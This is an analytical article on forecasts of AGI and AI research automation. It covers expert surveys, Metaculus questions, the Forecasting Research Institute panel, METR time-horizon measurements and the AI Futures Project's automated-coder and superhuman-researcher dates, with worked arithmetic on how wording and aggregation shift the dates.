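AI Impacts, a research group, has repeatedly surveyed machine learning researchers since 2016. The surveys' main question is about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which exists once unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents should ignore any advantage that comes purely from being human, such as being acceptable as a juror, and think of "feasibility, not adoption", so it doesn't matter whether anyone buys the machines.

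AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes two ways of asking for the date. In the fixed-probabilities format, a researcher states how many years it will take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years format, the researcher states how likely HLMI is within a given number of years, such as 10 or 20. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's answers to show the probability rising over time, then averages the curves and finds the year in which the average reaches 50%. For the 1,714 answers in 2023, that year was 2047.

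Averaging probabilities can give a very different date from averaging dates. Suppose three researchers give AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2032, 2040 and 2100 respectively, and their probabilities for arrival by 2040 are 85%, 50% and 5%. The average probability for 2040 is about 47%, so it reaches 50% soon after 2040, while the average of the three dates is 2057. If the third researcher says 2300 instead of 2100, the average date moves to 2124. The average probability for 2040 drops only to 45%, because the third researcher's probability can't fall below zero.

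The fixed-years format tends to produce later dates, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the 2023 results, even though both formats should give the same curve. A researcher might answer "20 years" when asked how long it will take for HLMI to have a 50% chance of arriving, but answer "30%" when asked how likely it is to arrive within 20 years. AI Impacts pools both formats, so its 2047 date is partly a compromise between them.

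### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

The surveys also ask about the full automation of labour, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. As with HLMI, the machines only have to be feasible. The table gives the years in which the pooled probability reached 50%.

| Responses collected | HLMI (every task) | Full automation of labour (every occupation) |
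|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | – |
| 2022 | 2059 or 2060, depending on the report | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

In 2023 the forecast date for full automation was 69 years later than the one for HLMI. It should have been no later, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, called this the weirdest part of the survey. He asked whether researchers really expected AI to surpass people at everything and then not replace them at work for generations, even with AI doing the AI research. He suspected they were avoiding thinking about it too hard.

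The survey teams haven't explained the gap either. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest round, says the survey's authors find the size of the gap unclear and think that differences in definition and wording may contribute. One plausible cause is that "task" makes respondents think of things AI already does, while "occupation" makes them think of a nurse or a judge, with patients, licences and public trust attached. They may then answer about adoption despite the instructions. If so, many of them have no settled view about the date and form one from whatever the question makes them picture.

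The question's wording affects forecasts more than recent developments in AI have. Between 2016 and 2024, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 19 years earlier. In the 2024 survey, asking about occupations instead of tasks moves the date 56 years later, about three times as far.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends pooling the two questions and reporting two points on the curve instead of a single median year. For the 2023 data, this gives a 20% chance by 2048 that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible, and an 80% chance by 2103. This 55-year range is a much fairer summary of the researchers' answers than "2047", but it averages over a contradiction between their answers to the two questions that nobody has resolved.

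AI Impacts published the fourth survey, in which the date moved from 2047 to 2042, in September 2026. It had collected the responses in December 2024, before GPT-5 and long before GPT-6 Astra, so the 2042 figure doesn't reflect how researchers reacted to either model.

The sample also has limits. Portfolio reports that the team wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023, received 2,052 responses (about 10%), and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The team thinks the sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at those venues. Those researchers see new models first, but they also have a financial interest in them.

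### Metaculus: a Turing test, an Atari game and a model car

Metaculus, a public forecasting site, defines AGI in its two main questions on the subject with short checklists rather than a broad phrase like "every task". Anyone can enter a forecast and revise it later, and the site publishes a median that gives recent forecasts more weight.

The "weakly general AI" question has been open since January 2020. An early version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, sets four criteria that a typical college-educated person could easily meet. The "first general AI system" question sets harder criteria that only some people could meet. Manifold, a play-money prediction market, lists them in its copy of the question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*.

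| | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a contest award | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to expose the machine |
| Knowledge and language | Score 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which common sense settles what a pronoun refers to | Score at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on a question set by Hendrycks and colleagues |
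| Mathematics or programming | Match the 75th percentile of students on SAT mathematics, reading images of the pages, after training on fewer than ten SAT exams | Solve 90% of the interview-level problems in the coding benchmark APPS with its first answer |
| Learning or physical skill | Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions, given suitable robot hardware |

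Both questions require a single system, integrated enough to explain its answer to an exam question or describe what it is doing in the game. A combination of four separate specialised programs doesn't qualify. Both can resolve through a direct demonstration or through a "confident credible statement" by the developers that a system meets the criteria. In a dispute, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. The resolution date is the day someone first publicly described the system and its capabilities, even if the judges decide much later.

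An executive's announcement of AGI would not by itself resolve either question. Brockman's "AGI era" and Huang's post on X don't mention a Turing test or an Atari game. But if OpenAI credibly stated that Astra met all four of the weaker question's criteria, that statement could resolve it without a public demonstration.

The choice of items also produces odd results. A system that did every office job perfectly but couldn't control a robot hand would not count as the "first general AI system", though the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI, described below, would not exclude it.

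### Why a date moved later while models improved

The weaker question's median moved from 2050 in early 2020 to October 2042, and about a year later to January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. More recent copies show smaller movements.

| Copy of the site | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | – |
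| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| February 2026 | – | April 2033 |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

The July and October 2025 figures come from the Metaculus question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, which Anthony (2020) put to the site's users. Longterm Wiki preserved the February 2026 figure, and the later rows are from Metaculus in June and October.

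Between July 2025 and June 2026, the median date for the weaker question moved almost 14 months later, from May 2027 to June 2028, although models were improving. Most of the shift can be explained by early dates passing without the question resolving. In July 2025, forecasters put a 25% chance on arrival before 28 December 2025. If we discard that quarter of the probability and change nothing else, the new median is the old 62.5th percentile, which is halfway in probability between the old median of May 2027 and the old upper quartile of May 2030. A straight line between those dates puts it in November 2028. The true figure would be somewhat earlier, because forecasters gave later dates less probability. They therefore needn't have become any more pessimistic about AI for the median to reach June 2028.

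In the October 2025 copy, the harder question had a lower quartile of October 2028, so little of its probability was on dates before June 2026. Its median moved slightly earlier between October 2025 and June 2026, whereas a general loss of confidence should have pushed both questions' dates back.

The question's wording determines whether better models can resolve it. In February 2026, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick argued that AI had met three of the four weaker criteria. He credited GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas, GPT-4 with the SAT and GPT-4.5 with a Turing test, which left only the Atari game. If he was right, further progress in mathematics or programming could bring the date forward only by making a successful run at the game more likely. Someone also has to attempt the 1980s game, which means exploring all 24 rooms,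 and no company makes money by doing that.

Mollick's count may be generous. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) considers the Turing test the hardest of the four items, because it is the only one with an opponent. Metaculus's administrators have interpreted it as a test by reasonably well-informed judges who try to expose the machine, and fooling casual users in conversation is much easier. The three successes he counts also come from three different models, while the question requires a single system that can do all four.

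Between June and October 2026, the median date for the weaker question moved almost ten months earlier, and the median for the harder one moved more than two years earlier. The criteria can't explain these shifts, because both questions had been open for years. The natural explanation is new evidence about AI, probably including the models released that summer and autumn, though the medians don't show what changed people's minds.

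In the October figures, the lower quartile for weakly general AI was 23 September 2026, a month before the date of the copy. Forecasters therefore gave a 25% chance that a qualifying system was already public by 23 September. Some of those forecasts may be out of date, but the position is coherent because the judges can decide in 2027 that a model had already qualified in 2026.

Metaculus also asks how long after weak AGI the first superintelligent AI will appear. The October median was 28.1 months, from 357 forecasters. Adding that to the weak AGI median of September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median for the first general AI system. Medians don't strictly add up in this way, and the general AI question had many more forecasters, about 1,900. Still, the three labels suggest that superintelligence would come last. One possible reason for the reversal is that the general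 AI question requires a system to assemble a model Ferrari.

### What "80% before 2100, median 2050" means

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting contests) and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a round held between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

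- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, judged by how well people performed in 2025.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

This definition of AGI is one of the most demanding in use. The word "every" means a single occupation can delay the date, so the jaggedness of AI capabilities pushes the forecast towards the date when AI meets the standard in the last occupation. The definition is also unusually careful. It fixes human performance at its 2025 level, so the standard doesn't rise as professionals start to use better AI, a problem that Morris and colleagues left open. It also limits cost, which OpenAI's charter doesn't.

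Respondents estimated the chance that more than half of the panel itself will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. They were therefore forecasting the opinions of future experts as well as the abilities of future machines, and a panel reluctant to agree could delay the date by years.

The median expert put that chance at 80%. Assuming it happens, the median expert gave a 25% probability that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

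The 2050 date is conditional on the panel eventually agreeing. Multiplying each probability by 0.8 accounts for the futures in which it never does.

| By the end of | Probability if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall probability by 2050 is therefore about 40%, so "experts expect AGI by 2050" is wrong if it means they consider it more likely than not. The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. That is halfway between the conditional probabilities for 2050 and 2065, which suggests an overall median of about 2057.

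This calculation is only approximate because it multiplies two group medians, and the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other. Consider a panel of three:

| Expert | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| B | 80% | 30% | 24% |
| C | 95% | 70% | 66.5% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 30% |

Multiplying the medians gives 40%, but the median of the experts' own overall forecasts is 30%. With other numbers, multiplying the medians could give a result that is too low. The institute could avoid the problem by multiplying each expert's two answers before taking a median.

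In the same round, the same forecasters gave very different dates for different milestones. The median expert expected AI to complete software tasks of eight hours or more with 80% success in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this in 2028. They therefore expected AI to do a full day's programming fairly reliably about 20 years before their conditional date for AGI, although an article could present either milestone's date as "when AI will match professionals".

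A survey with a looser definition gave very different results. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a Cybernews survey of 103 AI researchers, conducted in early October 2026. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. Of the respondents, 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% within three to five, which puts the median at around 2030. "A wide range" is far easier to satisfy than "every occupation", but the definition can't account for the whole difference, because the sample is small and the survey took place after Astra's release.

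### How earlier forecasts turned out

Few long-range forecasts have reached their dates, and the evidence so far is mixed. Metaculus's old median forecast for weakly general AI was January 2026, which passed without the question resolving. That isn't a clear failure, since a median leaves half the probability for later dates, but the forecast was too early if no system from before that date turns out to qualify.

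The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has underestimated the pace of AI progress on a measured benchmark. In the spring 2026 round, it forecast the length of the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year, as measured by METR. The starting point was 1.5 hours. Experts predicted 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes. More than four-fifths of the increase experts expected by December had happened in under three weeks.

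A second forecast may also prove too cautious. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert saw a 60% chance of AI solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Navier–Stokes problem is one of these famous open problems in mathematics. If OpenAI's proposed solution from September 2026 holds up, AI will have met the forecast's condition about 14 years before the deadline. That wouldn't refute a 60% forecast, but few people who expected a solution in 2026 would have put the chance by 2040 as low as 60%.

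Panellists have slightly raised their expectations. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, they rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

Another of the panel's results shows how a summary can add a wording problem. *Introducing LEAP* quotes the institute as saying that the average expert sees a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI writes prize-worthy novels, compresses years of research into days or weeks, outcompetes any software engineer and develops new cancer cures. A reader's reply, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025), says the institute may have seriously misreported the answers. It objects to presenting the results as probabilities,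 and recalls that wording changed people's estimates of existential risk in a 2023 survey by the institute. The scenario also combines achievements that could easily arrive years apart, so an expert who expects AI to outcompete any software engineer by 2028 but to write prize-worthy novels by 2040 has no good way to answer.

### What pooling can correct

The main argument for pooling forecasts is that optimists' and pessimists' errors partly cancel out, and nobody has to decide in advance whom to trust. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* calls it "no mean feat" that AI forecasting systems had approached the accuracy of the Metaculus community prediction by May 2026, though the site's professional forecasters were still well ahead of both. This is good evidence for pooling on questions that resolve soon and often. It is weaker evidence for pooling AGI forecasts, because a forecaster may never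 get feedback on a similar question.

Pooling can't remove mistakes that everyone shares. If one person's guess is typically wrong by σ years, and any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of *n* guesses is typically wrong by

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ *n*)

Suppose the standard deviation of individual errors, σ, is 20 years. If the errors were independent, the average of 1,580 guesses would typically be off by only about half a year. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, that average would be off by 14.1 years, only slightly better than the 14.8 years for an average of ten guesses. AI researchers read the same papers and try the same models, so their errors are surely correlated. The large samples in the AI Impacts surveys therefore reduce error much less than their size suggests.

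A pooled number can also hide what the forecasters think. A 50% chance by 2050 might mean that everyone is unsure, or that half the panel is certain it will happen by then and the other half is certain it won't. Murphy and colleagues found that experts' own uncertainty and disagreement between experts each accounted for about half of the variation in forecasts. Publishing the spread of individual answers would let readers distinguish the two.

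The panel may not include the people with the most information. Murphy and colleagues note that the vast majority of its forecasts fall far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. Those leaders see unreleased models, but they also use such predictions to raise money. The panel underestimated progress on METR's benchmark, which is some reason to move towards the leaders' view of near-term capabilities. It is weaker evidence about AGI as the institute defines it, because a model can get much better at software without matching the best professionals in every other occupation. Forecasters who work from measured trends expect much faster progress than the panel does. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

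## METR's time horizon and the AI Futures forecast: from a trend to a date

Most forecasts from measured trends start with METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes with a stated probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Because the unit is hours of work, a forecaster can fit a trend line to past models and extend it to the date when AI will handle a month's work. That date depends on the trend line, amount of work and success rate the forecaster chooses, and reasonable choices give dates several years apart.

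### Timing people to measure machines

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take seconds. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes about an hour, and the longest task takes 30 hours. METR paid skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average to do most of the tasks as fast as they could. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded, or a researcher's estimate if nobody succeeded or nobody tried.

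Each model then attempts each task about eight times. METR fits a logistic curve of the model's success rate against the logarithm of task length, which works out as

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^β)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, and *h* is the 50% horizon, because *p* is one half when *t* equals *h*. The steepness, β (beta), determines how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β).

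On the original tasks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizons at 289 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%. The first is 10.7 times the second, so β is ln 4 ÷ ln 10.7, or about 0.585. An eight-hour task is 1.66 times as long as the 50% horizon, and 1.66 to the power 0.585 is about 1.35, so the predicted chance of success is 1 ÷ (1 + 1.35), or 43%. The curve is so shallow that Opus 4.5 would complete almost as many eight-hour tasks as five-hour ones, but would still fail one in five 27-minute tasks.

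Near its 50% horizon, a model can succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes when METR first tested it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an AI can work unattended. Agents typically finish several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

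METR timed people who were new to each project, like a freelancer or a recent hire. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors real issues from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. A model with a 12-hour horizon might therefore handle only tasks that would take a maintainer 40 minutes to 2.4 hours.

### The current series and three doubling times

METR replaced the original tasks with a larger set of 228 in January 2026. The table shows 50% horizons on that set.

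| Model | Date | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first five figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) and predate a March correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. They are also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 of 2.8 to 12.2 hours.

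How fast the horizon is growing depends on which models the fitted line includes.

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

METR didn't retest the models from before 2023, so the 196-day figure in the third column uses those models' old scores. The new tasks alone shortened the estimated doubling time since 2024 by 20 days, mainly by raising the time horizon estimates for recent models and lowering them for old ones. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, discussed below, puts the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months, close to the new figure for models since 2023.

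Doubling times are much more reliable than individual horizons. If METR had overestimated every task's length by a factor of two, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. One untested possibility is that stronger professionals did the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short and could make the doubling time wrong too.

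### Why METR distrusts horizons above 16 hours

The March correction fixed the fitting procedure, which had penalized steep curves. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the penalty made every curve slightly too flat. For a strong model, a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task, so the mistake exaggerated the best models' horizons.

The larger problem is a shortage of long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 take eight hours or more, none takes more than 30 hours, and METR had timed people on only five of those 31. The lengths of the other 26 are estimates, and METR found that about a fifth of such estimates are wrong by more than a factor of four. Once a model passes most of the longest tasks, its 50% point lies where there is almost no data, so the assumed shape of the curve largely determines the estimated time horizon. METR acknowledged in its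 *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that even the enlarged set was almost too easy by then.

Opus 4.6 shows how fragile the figures had become. Its 12-hour horizon drops to 7 hours 11 minutes without the tasks that METR had made public. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them, and METR thinks the model is just good at the kind of optimisation these tasks require. In another check, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes. Its horizon fell from 12 hours to nine despite the better record, because removing a few odd failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper.

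In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse where the work required judgement (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

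### From 12 hours to a month's work

To turn the trend into a date, a forecaster counts the doublings between the current horizon and a threshold:

time needed = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ current horizon)

A working month is 167 hours, which is 13.9 times Opus 4.6's horizon, or 3.8 doublings. The table starts from that model's release in early February 2026 and uses 70 minutes as the model's 80% horizon.

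| Threshold | Doublings | 89 days each | 4 months each | 196 days each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working week (40 hours), 50% success | 1.7 | July 2026 | September 2026 | January 2027 |
| Working month (167 hours), 50% | 3.8 | January 2027 | May 2027 | February 2028 |
| Working month, 80% | 7.2 | November 2027 | June 2028 | December 2029 |
| Working year (2,000 hours), 50% | 7.4 | November 2027 | July 2028 | January 2030 |

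The date when AI can do a month's work shifts by 13 months depending on the doubling time alone. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays it by another 10 to 22 months, about as much as requiring a year's work instead of a month's. Comparing the AI with a project's maintainers instead of newcomers would add 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, or 9 to 17 months if each doubling takes four months.

These dates also assume a constant doubling time. METR finds that a steady exponential fits the data from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. But *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* disputes how much the data can reveal about the shape of the curve, and different shapes can look alike for years before they diverge. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. The horizon then reaches a month of work about two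 months earlier than in the table, and a year of work about eight months earlier. Infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in mid-2029.

Progress could also slow. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* attributes the fast pace since 2024 to rapid growth in reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts. It predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of computing budgets and can no longer expand so quickly.

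Cautious extrapolations have done badly so far. Kwa and colleagues projected in 2025 that AI would reach a one-month horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031, and all three dates in the table are earlier. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher describes a forecast from early 2026, when the best measured horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. A month later, the forecast looked much too conservative.

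An AI system with a one-month horizon would still not be AGI by most definitions, because METR's tasks are mainly in computing. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other areas, including self-driving and using a computer's graphical interface. Horizons in those areas also grew exponentially, but their lengths differed widely, and METR expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across all valuable work.

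### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A broader measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, which combines scores from many benchmarks. It assigns each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a steepness α (alpha), and predicts the model's score on the benchmark as

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

Epoch estimates all of these values together from existing results. A harder benchmark can separate two models that both score 98% on an old one. Models tested on both benchmarks connect the two, so the index can compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 even if they have no test in common.

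According to the figures used in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), the frontier was at 161 in August 2026 and rising by about 15 points a year. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 161 and a steepness of 0.1, a model at that frontier would score 50%. The best model would score 82% a year later and 95% the year after that. Progress on the benchmark would seem to slow, even though the index rose by the same amount each year.

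At that rate the index would reach 200 in early 2029, but nobody knows what a system at 200 could do. The scale has no human comparison group, and no value on it marks the arrival of AGI. Like the AGI Score's total, the index can also hide a system's weaknesses.

Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection in *General capability*. One degree Celsius is always the same increase in temperature, but nothing guarantees that one point on an AI measure always represents the same increase in ability. Lewis argues that benchmarks can show that one model is better than another, but not how much better. If so, a claim that AI progress has doubled in speed depends on an arbitrary unit.

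I think the objection is right about ability itself, but the index can still be useful for forecasting if its points have a stable relationship with something people care about. For example, the leading AI company's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 ECI points, though that relationship may not last.

### Three routes to an automated coder

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, is best known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. The group's main coding milestone is the automated coder, reached when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

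The group first dated this milestone by extrapolating METR's time horizon, which requires guessing how long a horizon an automated coder needs. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cut the required horizon from three years to one and adopted the doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months. The shorter requirement removes 1.6 doublings, which alone moves the date six or seven months earlier. By August the group had concluded that the required horizon was unclear and that possibly no finite horizon would be enough.

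It therefore added two other methods. The one it prefers uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so the forecasters extrapolate the excess over 1:

time needed = doubling time × log₂((uplift required − 1) ÷ (current uplift − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated in August that current uplift was 2, that its excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder corresponded to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, the excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The first row of the table uses his estimates, and each of the other rows changes one of them.

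| Current uplift | Doubling time of the excess | Uplift required | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2029 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |

The evidence for these inputs is weak. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because developers who found AI useful were less willing to take part. The uplift reported in Anthropic's staff surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. After a correction for an unusually strong model, this gives the 3.5-month doubling time. But the 1.25 is a median for 30 of the heaviest users and the 4 is a geometric mean, so the two aren't strictly comparable.

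The other new method extrapolates revenue. The AI Futures Project fits an exponential curve to revenue against ECI and guesses how much the leading company would be earning when it first had an automated coder. In its median estimates, revenue grows five- to sevenfold a year. At sixfold growth, a tenfold error in the guessed revenue moves the date by about 15 months.

The full model also includes a feedback loop in which faster algorithmic progress produces better AI, which then does more of the research and speeds up progress further. In August the group slowed this loop slightly, because a company has to train a new model before it benefits from better algorithms.

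All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the same few people chose the inputs for every method. They acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and Eli Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before setting his own uplift estimates.

### METR's study of Anthropic and the November forecast

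The forecasts changed sharply in November, mostly because of one report by METR, which had examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff from 12 August to 29 October. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In September, Anthropic had reported no sustained doubling.

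The central measurement is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that it rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and 29 afterwards, or 1.9 times as fast. But this ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR changed its assumptions about how difficult the questions were, and 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. The ratio also depends on unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone are consistent with unchanged progress apart from a single jump at Claude Mythos.

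METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check this because, before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR also warned that the index covers easily verified tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement, although further automation could equally make progress faster than the index indicates.

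Lifland and colleagues concluded in November that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which is the original rate of 1 plus 80% of the extra 0.9. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% even in the most aggressive version of their model. They then used several methods to estimate when AI would become a superhuman researcher, the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

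| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in research taste (skill at choosing what to investigate) in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of labour uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's work at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the full model's runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

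The last method keeps only the few of the model's simulated futures that had already accelerated fastest. This is correct if the 1.7 figure is accurate, but if the true figure is 1.3, the forecast comes from the wrong runs. Most of the other methods also rely on data from Anthropic, so an error there would affect several rows.

Zvi Mowshowitz broadly welcomes the new forecast, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also asks whether forecasters should be so sensitive to a few points on one graph.

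### Moving medians and the grading of *AI 2027*

The group's forecasts have moved both earlier and later. Lifland's median for AGI, which he defines as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, went from 2031 in April 2025 to about 2035 in January 2026. The table shows later forecasts for the narrower milestones.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo's median) |
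| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% chance before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 (all the authors) |

The dates moved earlier even though a superhuman researcher is a harder milestone than an automated coder. In November the authors also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. All of these recent forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development, so a slowdown by a government or company would not prove them wrong.

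The group also compares its scenario, *AI 2027*, with actual progress. The scenario's dates, which were never a consensus forecast, were close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He adds that the team accepted that a detailed story is less likely to come true than a vague one. In August 2026 the group estimated that progress had been 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. For example, a measure that took 15 months to rise as far as the scenario predicted for 12 would be moving at 80% of the scenario's pace. At 75% of that pace overall, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

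The scenario was right that early 2026 would be about coding automation and that Chinese models would be roughly six months behind (the group measured seven). It was wrong that China would have consolidated its AI projects by mid-2026, and most wrong about how prominent AI would be in public opinion. Research uplift also lagged well behind the scenario. The group now thinks this is partly because AI was helping less in early 2025 than they had assumed.

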